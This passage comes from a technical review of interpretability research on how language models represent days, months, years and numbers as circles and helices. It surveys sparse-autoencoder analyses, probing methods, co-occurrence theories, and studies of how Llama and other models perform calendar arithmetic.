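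Later work has mostly tested the third of these explanations, weak clustering. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) started with nine concepts whose shape they could already see, including colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. In activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the values of each concept lay along a curve or surface, called a representation manifold. The team then examined how SAEs trained on ordinary text divide up these manifolds.

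They distinguish three possibilities. In capture, a small fixed group of entries rebuilds the whole manifold, using no more entries than the number of dimensions in the flat subspace that contains it, which is two for a circle. In shattering, each entry covers its own patch, and entries for different patches are rarely active together. In dilution, many entries cover overlapping regions, and no small group can rebuild the whole manifold.

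All three occurred in a synthetic test. Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and built each input from four of them. They trained SAEs with 512 entries and varied how many could be active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best when the limit was near four. Lower limits shattered the shapes across unrelated groups of entries, and higher limits diluted them.

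For the language model, they trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and focused on the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each manifold, they repeatedly picked the entry that explained the most remaining variation. The share of variation explained kept rising well after the number of entries picked exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which places these SAEs in the diluted regime.

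The entries for years are an example of dilution. Most of the SAEs had entries for the last digit, which activated every ten years, and entries that carried information about the decade. Together they could reconstruct 1987, but no single entry's activation rose steadily with the year. If a network's behaviour depended on how recent a date was, someone reading its dictionary one entry at a time would find detectors for final digits and decades, and would need a whole group of them to write "more recent" as a formula.

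The same problem arises when eight dictionary vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, even though they reconstruct every point on it without error. The first entry has a strength of 0.54 both at the point midway between the first and second vectors and at the point midway between the first and eighth. Its strength alone therefore cannot distinguish the two points, although all eight strengths together identify each one exactly. A dictionary of directions can thus reconstruct a curved feature well even when no single entry represents it, and a low reconstruction error does not reveal this problem.

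The choice of entries is also partly arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their individual entries matched poorly, although the arrangement of points on a single manifold was very similar across SAEs. Two researchers who trained different SAEs could write different formulas for the same goal, and comparing the formulas term by term would not show that they were equivalent.

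#### Grouping entries by when they are active

Recovering a manifold from an SAE means finding out which entries belong together. Cosine similarity can fail at this, because two entries that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and two that cover distant patches may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which entries are active on the same inputs. They set $s_i = 1$ when entry $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ when it is not, and fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

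$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often entry $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly entries $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together or exclude each other, after controlling for all the others. Captured manifolds should produce positive couplings, shattered ones negative couplings, and diluted ones a mixture.

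They compared five measures of similarity on colours, days and temperatures, using the top three entries for each concept. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three concepts most cleanly, while cosine similarity did not separate them. This supports the suspicion that Engels and colleagues' clustering missed features, but the test covered only nine entries, and cosine similarity had already revealed the weekday circle in two models.

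When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups of entries for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which encodes the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard regrouping entries as a workaround, because entries that respond to several things at once make it harder to tell which ones are active together.

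### Starting from a known concept

One can avoid dictionaries altogether by choosing a concept in advance and labelling examples with its values. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, describes the manifold of a concept with values $z$ as

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z),$$

where each $f_k$ is a function of the concept's value and each $u_k$ is a vector in activation space. An ordinary linear probe for dates fixes the function in advance, usually as the date itself. Modell's method learns it. The first stage looks for the smooth function $f$ and the linear readout $w \cdot x + b$ of the activation $x$ that agree best, by minimising

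$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - w \cdot x - b)^2\big].$$

It then searches for the next-best function that is uncorrelated with those already found. Every $f$ must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out constant solutions. The second stage finds each $u_k$ by regressing the activations on $f_k(z)$. The vectors $w_k$ are therefore used to read the feature from the activations, and the vectors $u_k$ describe how the network writes it into them.

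The learned functions show why a curve can hold more readable information than a line. If release dates lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, some linear readouts can peak in the 1970s, whereas on a straight line every linear readout would rise or fall steadily with the date. Modell tested this on Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The top five functions, rotated to make them easier to interpret, roughly separated the decades. On held-out works, the linear readouts explained between 34% and 44% of the variance in these functions, so the separation is far from sharp. With 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions picked out individual states.

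Modell then used the curve for steering. For 1,400 works, he added a large multiple of $\phi(z)$ for a target year $z$ to the activation at the end of the title and recorded the release year the model gave. This shifted some answers towards the target, but success depended heavily on the target year. Steering worked best at layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The experiment shows that the model uses this part of the activation, but it doesn't show that the curvature matters, because it steered only along the fitted curve.

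The method may need tens of thousands of examples for a large model. Its theory also assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the activation. That can't be quite true of popular music, because a song's genre is a good clue to its decade, so some of what looks like a representation of time could be a representation of style.

### Comparing candidate shapes

Modell's method returns a shape without saying whether a simpler one would fit as well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, approach the problem from the other end. They propose several shapes and measure how well each one fits. A shape is a rule for the distance $d_{ij}$ between any two labels. For dates on a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is

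$$d_{ij} = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j|,$$

which puts 31 December next to 1 January. The method finds a linear map $W$ from activations to three dimensions that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. On held-out examples it then computes the stress,

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|W(x_i - x_j)\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2},$$

and the shape with the lowest stress wins. They tried seven shapes on eight versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described three people and asked which of them fitted a description, such as having been born first. The last column gives the range of the winning scores over the eight models, where higher is better.

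| What the question was about | Most common best shape | Models (of 8) | $-\log S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date within the year | Circle | 7 | 2.1–3.3 |
| Time of day | Circle | 7 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Year of a historical event | Semicircle | 6 | 1.1–2.6 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 8 | 2.7–3.4 |
| How often something recurs | Logarithmic line | 8 | 3.4–3.9 |
| Season of a date | Separate clusters | 8 | 6.0–8.5 |
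| Part of the day | Separate clusters | 8 | 6.2–8.8 |
| Whether a month is warm or cold | Separate clusters | 4 | 6.0–7.5 |

A good score shows only that some linear map arranges the labels in the proposed shape. The map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the shape need not be visible in the activations themselves. Like the one-hot code for days, a one-hot code for months would fit both a circle and a semicircle perfectly. The evidence for a shape is therefore that it scores better than the others, and the margins were often so small that Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to rank the shapes. As a caveat to the logarithmic lines, they also note that the durations and frequencies in their prompts were already spaced logarithmically.

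These comparisons raise doubts about two earlier examples. Engels and colleagues described the years of the twentieth century as a circle, but here a semicircle usually fits better, and Bhalla and colleagues classify years as a helix. The models and prompts differ, so all three descriptions could be right. The second example is latitude and longitude, the standard case of a feature that splits into two directions. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than a flat map in all three models that Tiblias and colleagues tested. On a sphere, longitude is an angle, so no single direction represents it.

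The shape also depends on the question. In one Llama model, birth dates formed a circle at the words that stated them. At the end of the prompt, they still formed a circle when the question was who was oldest, but separated into clusters when the question was who was born in summer. A complete description of the shape of dates in this model therefore has to specify the position in the text and the task.

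To test whether the model uses these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise in the first layer to the two dimensions they had found for dates. Accuracy fell, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore needs the information in those two dimensions, but the test doesn't show whether the shape matters, because noise there would lower accuracy whatever the shape. Among the three Llama models that performed above chance, better-fitting shapes went with higher accuracy (a correlation of about 0.5). But the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, which had the best-fitting circle of dates of all eight models, chose the right person only 36% of the time, when guessing among the three names would give 33%.

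## How the statistics of language produce circles

Superposition alone does not explain why the days are arranged around their circle in calendar order. Researchers have since traced that order to the fact that days or months close together in time appear near each other in text more often than distant ones. A model that captures this pattern will arrange the words in a circle even if it never has to work out which day comes three days after Friday.

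### From a table of similarities to a circle

The effect is easiest to see in word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier result about these models. Training approximately makes the inner product of two words' vectors equal to their normalised co-occurrence,

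$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ measure how common each word is. $M_{ij}$ is 0 when two words meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they meet three times as often.

Karkada and colleagues' main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart the two words are in time or space. Suppose the similarity of two days is 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 when they are 0, 1, 2 or 3 days apart. If the columns run from Monday to Sunday, Monday's row in the table is (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5). The other rows are the same list shifted cyclically, so the table is a circulant matrix.

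The eigenvectors of a matrix are the vectors that it only rescales. For a circulant matrix they are waves, because shifting a wave $v_j = e^{2\pi i k j/7}$ by $d$ days only multiplies it by a constant. Writing $c_d$ for the similarity at distance $d$, the matrix multiplies this wave by

$$\lambda_k = c_0 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{3} c_d \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{7}\right).$$

For $k=0$ the wave is constant and its eigenvalue is 2.6. For $k=1$ the eigenvalue is $1 + 2(0.5 \times 0.623 - 0.2 \times 0.223 - 0.1 \times 0.901) \approx 1.35$. For $k=2$ and $k=3$ it is about 0.54 and 0.30. Waves running in opposite directions have the same eigenvalue, so each of the last three values belongs to a pair of eigenvectors, one cosine and one sine.

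Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate of the word vectors. The constant eigenvector gives every day the same coordinate, which disappears when PCA subtracts the average. The leading pair that remains places day $j$ at

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_1}{7}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right),$$

which is a circle of radius 0.62 with the days in calendar order. The other pairs also draw circles, but in different orders.

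| Eigenvalue of the pair | Turns around the circle per week | Share of the variation between days | Monday's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1 | 61.6% | Sunday and Tuesday |
| 0.54 | 2 | 24.6% | Thursday and Friday |
| 0.30 | 3 | 13.8% | Wednesday and Saturday |

The smaller pairs are not zero, so the days also differ outside the plane of the calendar circle. A linear readout of all six coordinates can therefore equal 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day, which no linear readout of the calendar plane alone can do. A goal could then depend, through a linear readout, on whether the day is Monday.

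Translation symmetry guarantees circles, but the leading circle follows calendar order only because similarity falls with distance. Swapping the values 0.5 and 0.1 would put Monday between Thursday and Friday on the leading circle. In a one-hot code, the three eigenvalues are equal, so no order stands out. A day's similarity to itself adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it changes the shares in the table but not the ranking.

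### Months, years and places

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings of 25,000 words, which they built from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They did not test weekdays. For months, co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with separation. In the limit of many closely spaced dates, an exponential decline makes the $n$-th eigenvalue proportional to

$$\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2},$$

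where a larger $\sigma$ means a slower decline. The second circle is therefore at least half as wide as the first, whatever the value of $\sigma$. Adding one of its coordinates to the calendar circle bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringle crisp, and the month embeddings have this shape.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the month test on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. A table that depended only on the separation between months accounted for 87% of the variation in their actual co-occurrence. The embeddings contained two circles with median steps of 31 and 66 degrees per month, close to the ideal 30 and 60. The months' positions matched the predicted ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month labels.

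Years do not wrap around, so their table is not circulant. An exponential decline still produces waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and the first two components form an open horseshoe. This could explain why a semicircle usually fitted years better than a circle in the comparisons by Tiblias and colleagues. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves for the years 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's heavy coverage breaks the symmetry. A linear probe can still recover the date from these curves, because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. The probe's error shrinks as it can use more components.

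For places, the theory predicts waves across a map, with the longest waves accounting for the most variation. Karkada and colleagues found such patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The states are unevenly spaced, so they had to calculate the predicted patterns numerically, and the agreement is only qualitative.

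*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, too, cyclic concepts (days and months) form closed loops, while concepts that are merely ordered (letters and ages) form open curves. This fits the theory, but the prompts were mostly addition questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday, so the task may also have influenced the shapes.

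For simplicity, the theory assumes that the co-occurrence matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues in the Wikipedia data are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, which allows negative eigenvalues, gives the same waves. Their predictions for the components' frequencies and relative sizes hold up well, but those for the absolute sizes usually do not.

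### The circle without any month pairs

The circle does not come only from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry in the table to zero, the value for chance co-occurrence, and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the co-occurrences they had deleted.

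The rest of the vocabulary supplies the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In Karkada and colleagues' model, each word $i$ has a preferred time of year $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ peaks at zero. Averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of two words depend only on the gap between their preferred times, so translation symmetry follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes only 144 entries. With one dimension for each of the 25,000 words, the embeddings could reproduce the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions they keep only the strongest patterns, and the yearly cycle is one of these.

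A smaller experiment supports this explanation. A table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months after the same deletion. Number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. A language model could therefore learn a month circle from text about skiing and hurricanes, without doing any calendar arithmetic.

### Circles from compression

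Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by studying superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They show that interference between features can be useful when the features have realistic correlations. In the standard picture, which rests on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), interference is noise that a network has to keep small. *Toy Models* also reported that correlated features sometimes merge, and described this as "PCA-like behavior".

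They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained a network to compress this list and reconstruct it. With $f_i = 1$ if word $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, the reconstruction is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the word's direction, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference. "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, so the presence of "December" raises the reconstructed value of "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", interference improved its reconstruction. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, because their directions point all around the circle. This may also explain why Engels and colleagues found "winter" between December and January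 in Mistral.

With 1,000 dimensions, the learned month vectors formed the same circle that PCA produced from the raw word lists. Training on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, also produced a weekday circle. A linear decoder could recover which months were present, explaining 98% of the variance.

In this set-up, every word is a one-dimensional feature by construction, and the contributions add. Prieto and colleagues therefore argue that a circle need not contradict either version of the linear representation hypothesis, since compressing ordinary directions can produce one. A circle is thus weaker evidence of a genuinely two-dimensional feature. The directions are still not independent. In the plane of a circle with evenly spaced weekdays, projecting Tuesday onto Monday's direction gives 62% of Monday's own score.

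The two theories differ on what happens when a model has more dimensions. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, extra dimensions add the smaller circles and leave the calendar circle in place, because the vectors have to reproduce the word co-occurrences. Prieto and colleagues' network only has to output which words are present, and perpendicular directions work best for that. As they widened the network, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle faded, while Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their order up to greater widths. Representing which words occur together helps a model predict the next word, so language models are probably closer to the first case. Neither paper tests this by varying the width of a language model.

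### Distances along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) start from the concept rather than deriving its shape from word counts. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance $d$ between them, such as dates, with distance counted in days around the year. They assume that values correspond continuously and one-to-one to unit vectors in activation space, and that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a decreasing function $g$ of squared distance.

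Their main theorem is that lengths along the curve are then proportional to lengths in the concept. The squared distance between two unit vectors is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. For two values a small distance $d$ apart, the cosine is about $1 + g'(0)d^2$, so the vectors are about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ apart. Adding up many small steps gives the same factor for a path of any length. Straight-line distances between far-apart values need not be proportional, because the curve can bend.

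The team tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on twentieth-century years in GPT-2. For dates, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance around the year. The evidence for colours was weaker. The years lay in almost perfect order along their curve, but recent years were farther apart. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the team measured years as $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. They chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

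They also found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral bend through a third principal component. Their explanation is that the bending lets later layers read more functions of the day or month linearly. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the bends are the smaller circles, and they appear whether or not later layers read them. Both accounts could be correct, since a network may use structure that would have appeared anyway.

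### What co-occurrence leaves unexplained

Some circles do come from calculation. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers were correlated in the data, yet the number embeddings formed circles. The network had 94% accuracy with only the coordinates of these circles and 3% without them. To tell the two origins apart, they suggest checking whether an arrangement matches co-occurrence. This check cannot distinguish them for days and months, because arithmetic on the calendar and co-occurrence in text both favour calendar order.

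Number embeddings also show that the data do not fully determine what a network learns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with about 300 million parameters and found that their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 had components that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These components still appeared when the team replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall number frequencies, which destroyed all co-occurrence. But a linear probe could no longer read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from its embedding.

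The architecture also mattered. On the original text, a probe for the last digit scored 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, when applied to a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The probe scored at chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, although the LSTM's embeddings had a stronger component with period 10. That component shows only that the averages for different last digits are far apart, and numbers with the same last digit can still be so spread out that the groups overlap.

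The theory also does not account for context, because it gives each word one fixed vector. Karkada and colleagues had to leave "May" out when they computed the plane of the month embeddings, because its other meaning as a verb pulls it off the circle. In Gemma 2 2B, the prompt "The month of the year is May" moves it back towards the circle over successive layers. The theory does not explain this correction, or why the shape that Tiblias and colleagues found for birth dates changed with the question.

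## Whether language models calculate with the weekday and month circles

Even if word statistics put the days in a circle, a model could still use that circle to calculate. It could find the day three days after Friday by rotating Friday's point three sevenths of a turn. Engels and colleagues showed that moving a day around its circle changes the answers of two language models, and they suspected that the models calculate by rotation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the same kind of calculation through Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

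### Small networks that add with circles

The idea of calculating by rotation came from small transformers trained only on modular addition. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) that networks which generalise to unseen sums arrange the numbers in circles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out how a one-layer network uses such circles to add modulo 113. The network gives each number $a$ the coordinates $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$ for five different frequencies $w$, and combines the coordinates of two numbers through the identity

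$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and the matching one for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score, called a logit, which is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos w(a+b-c)$ over the five frequencies. Only at the correct answer do all five terms peak together. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

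Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the "clock" algorithm and described a second one, the "pizza", that starts from the same circles. The clock multiplies coordinates, whereas the pizza averages the two points and works from their midpoint. On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, or two o'clock. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Their network used several circles with different spacings to make up for this, and got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

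Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are two algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed the inputs to neurons in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that these inputs filled the same disc of midpoints in both. They conclude that both kinds of network use one algorithm and that the clock in its original form does not arise in practice. They also cite *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which found that such networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of recovering a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. Finding circles in these one-layer networks was therefore not enough to show which algorithm the networks used.

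### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues gave language models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", each after a short sentence about calendar maths. They paired every starting day with every offset from one to seven days, and every starting month with every offset from one to twelve months. They took the day or month with the highest logit as the model's answer.

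| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but cannot do the task, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them. The two larger models failed at plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

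To test whether the larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues first located it in the activations at the word for the starting day. They reduced these activations to their five leading principal components. Within those five dimensions, they fitted a linear map, the circular probe, that sends each day $\alpha$ as nearly as possible to its ideal point on a circle, $c(\alpha) = (\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$. They then replaced the activation with

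$$x^{*} = \bar{x} + W^{\top}P^{+}\big(c(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all the prompts, $W$ projects onto the five components, $P$ is the probe and $P^{+}$ its pseudo-inverse. The new activation has the angle of a different day $\alpha'$ and is average in every other respect. The averaging matters because a model may store the day in several places, and a copy of the original day could otherwise counteract the edit.

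They made 294 such edits for days and 1,584 for months in each model, and measured how far each edit moved the logits from the original answer towards the answer for the new day or month. In the early layers, the edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. This is strong evidence that two numbers are enough for the rest of the model to identify the day in the prompt. The edit also usually worked better than copying all five principal components from such a prompt. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the circle, because copying the components left the rest of the original activation in place.

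Engels and colleagues then tested points that don't correspond to any real day. In layer 5 of Mistral, they swept through 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, ranging from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's answer at each point. They concluded from the pattern of answers that the angle encodes the day. Whether points between two days have their own meaning is a separate question that bears on whether the circle is continuous.

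The circular probe was trained on the arithmetic prompts, so it might have found a plane specific to them. To check, Engels and colleagues repeated the edit in the plane they had found by clustering SAE entries, which came mostly from ordinary text. In layer 8 of Mistral, edits in the SAE plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for the circular probe. When they used both layer 8 planes to edit layer 6, the SAE plane still produced a lead of 2.32 logits, while the probe had no effect. The model therefore uses the circle found in ordinary text to represent the day in these calculations, and the SAE located that circle more robustly than the probe did.

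The edits stopped working after about layer 17. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes each token separately. Engels and colleagues found that attention copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt in layers 15 to 17, and that MLPs at that token compute the answer. They saw no circle for the answer in the leading principal components there, but a clear one remained in layer 25 of Mistral after they subtracted everything that depended on the starting day alone or on the number of days alone. From this they suggested that the late MLPs might use the clock or pizza algorithm.

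### Numbers as a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B do ordinary addition, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation at a number $a$ is close to a linear function of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the shape would be a helix, a curve that circles a line while advancing along it. They call the full shape a generalised helix, and each cosine and sine pair is known as a Fourier feature. The pair with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the pair with period 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even.

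"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix by running GPT-J on a sum and replacing the activation at the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for another number. This raised the logit of the answer that the other number would give by up to 7.21. Using the other number's real activation raised it by up to 8.34, using nine principal components by up to 6.13, and using a nine-term polynomial by up to 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. The principal components worked better than the helix on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

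Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the clock algorithm, rotating the helix for $a$ by the angles for $b$. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum at the last token, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The researchers suspect this is because Llama uses a different type of MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs.

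### August plus six

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums. With offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

They first used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model does the calculation. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they found one eight-dimensional subspace for the starting month and another for the number of months to add. Swapping either between two prompts changed the answer as predicted in more than 93% of cases. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and a subspace for the answer appeared. They found the same sequence for weekdays, hours and plain sums, although DAS separated the two inputs less cleanly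 for the sums. The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

If all four tasks share one mechanism, a partial result from one should work in another. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer February, the month corresponding to 14. Across such edits, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answered unedited month questions correctly. When they instead copied the subspace from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14. In more than 60% of the edits in this direction, it gave the expected number or sometimes that number plus 100. These edits never made the model more likely to answer with a month.

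This result is hard to explain if the model rotates August around the month circle, because 2 and 14 are the same point on a circle with twelve positions, so the rotation would leave no record that the sum was 14. Yet Llama distinguishes between such sums. For example, month questions whose numbers added up to 3 and to 15 both have the answer March, but copying them into a plain sum gave different numbers.

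The model stores the sum as Fourier features. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes for these features only on plain sums, and recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes again showed circles with base-ten periods when applied to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The angles for August plus six show how addition can work on such circles.

| Period | Angle for August (8) | Angle for six | Total, less full turns | What the total gives |
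|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | The sum is even |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | Remainder 4 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | The last digit is 4 |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | Remainder 14 after division by 20 |

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, so the model needs a longer period to tell 14, which means February, from 4, which means April. The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. For example, 13 and 14 are only 18 degrees apart on the circle with period 20, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons that track odd and even sums, the model gave less probability to the right month and more to the months on either side.

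To test whether the model uses these features, researchers rotated them to match a different sum. Setting the features to 6, for example, should make the model answer June whatever the question. On average this worked in all four tasks, but the researchers had to make the features ten times their normal size, and the edit failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". The features in layer 18 may therefore not fully determine what the later layers do.

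#### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write mainly into the answer subspace for plain sums, and found 28, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. The neurons they found in the same way for months (16), weekdays (15) and hours (26) were all among those 28, except for one of the hours neurons. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with one of the periods as the sum increases, and the neuron writes to the circle with that period. Each neuron also multiplies two factors, and in 17 of the 28, one factor responds mostly to the starting point and the other mostly to the offset. These products may be part of the step that combines the two numbers, which Kantamneni and Tegmark had been looking for.

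The table gives the model's accuracy with the MLP intact, with only the 28 neurons active, and with only those 28 switched off. The calendar and clock questions use offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

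The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution in every task. But without them, accuracy is still well above chance, so the model must have other ways to get some of the answers.

#### Errors at the end of the year

The model's mistakes also point to ordinary addition. If the model rotated around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January, because a circle has no beginning. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less. Its accuracy fell to 68% for sums up to 24 and to 31% for sums up to 36. Longer offsets may account for some of this decline, but the edits suggest that the model often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. For questions it had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", copying the answer subspace into a plain sum still gave the correct total (30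 in this example) in 63% of cases.

The detailed results that Engels and colleagues published for Mistral also give some reason to doubt that it answers by rotation. Seven days after any weekday is the same weekday, so questions that add seven days should be the easiest to answer by rotation. Mistral got all seven of them wrong, but it got eleven of the twelve corresponding questions about adding twelve months right, so the evidence from its errors is mixed.

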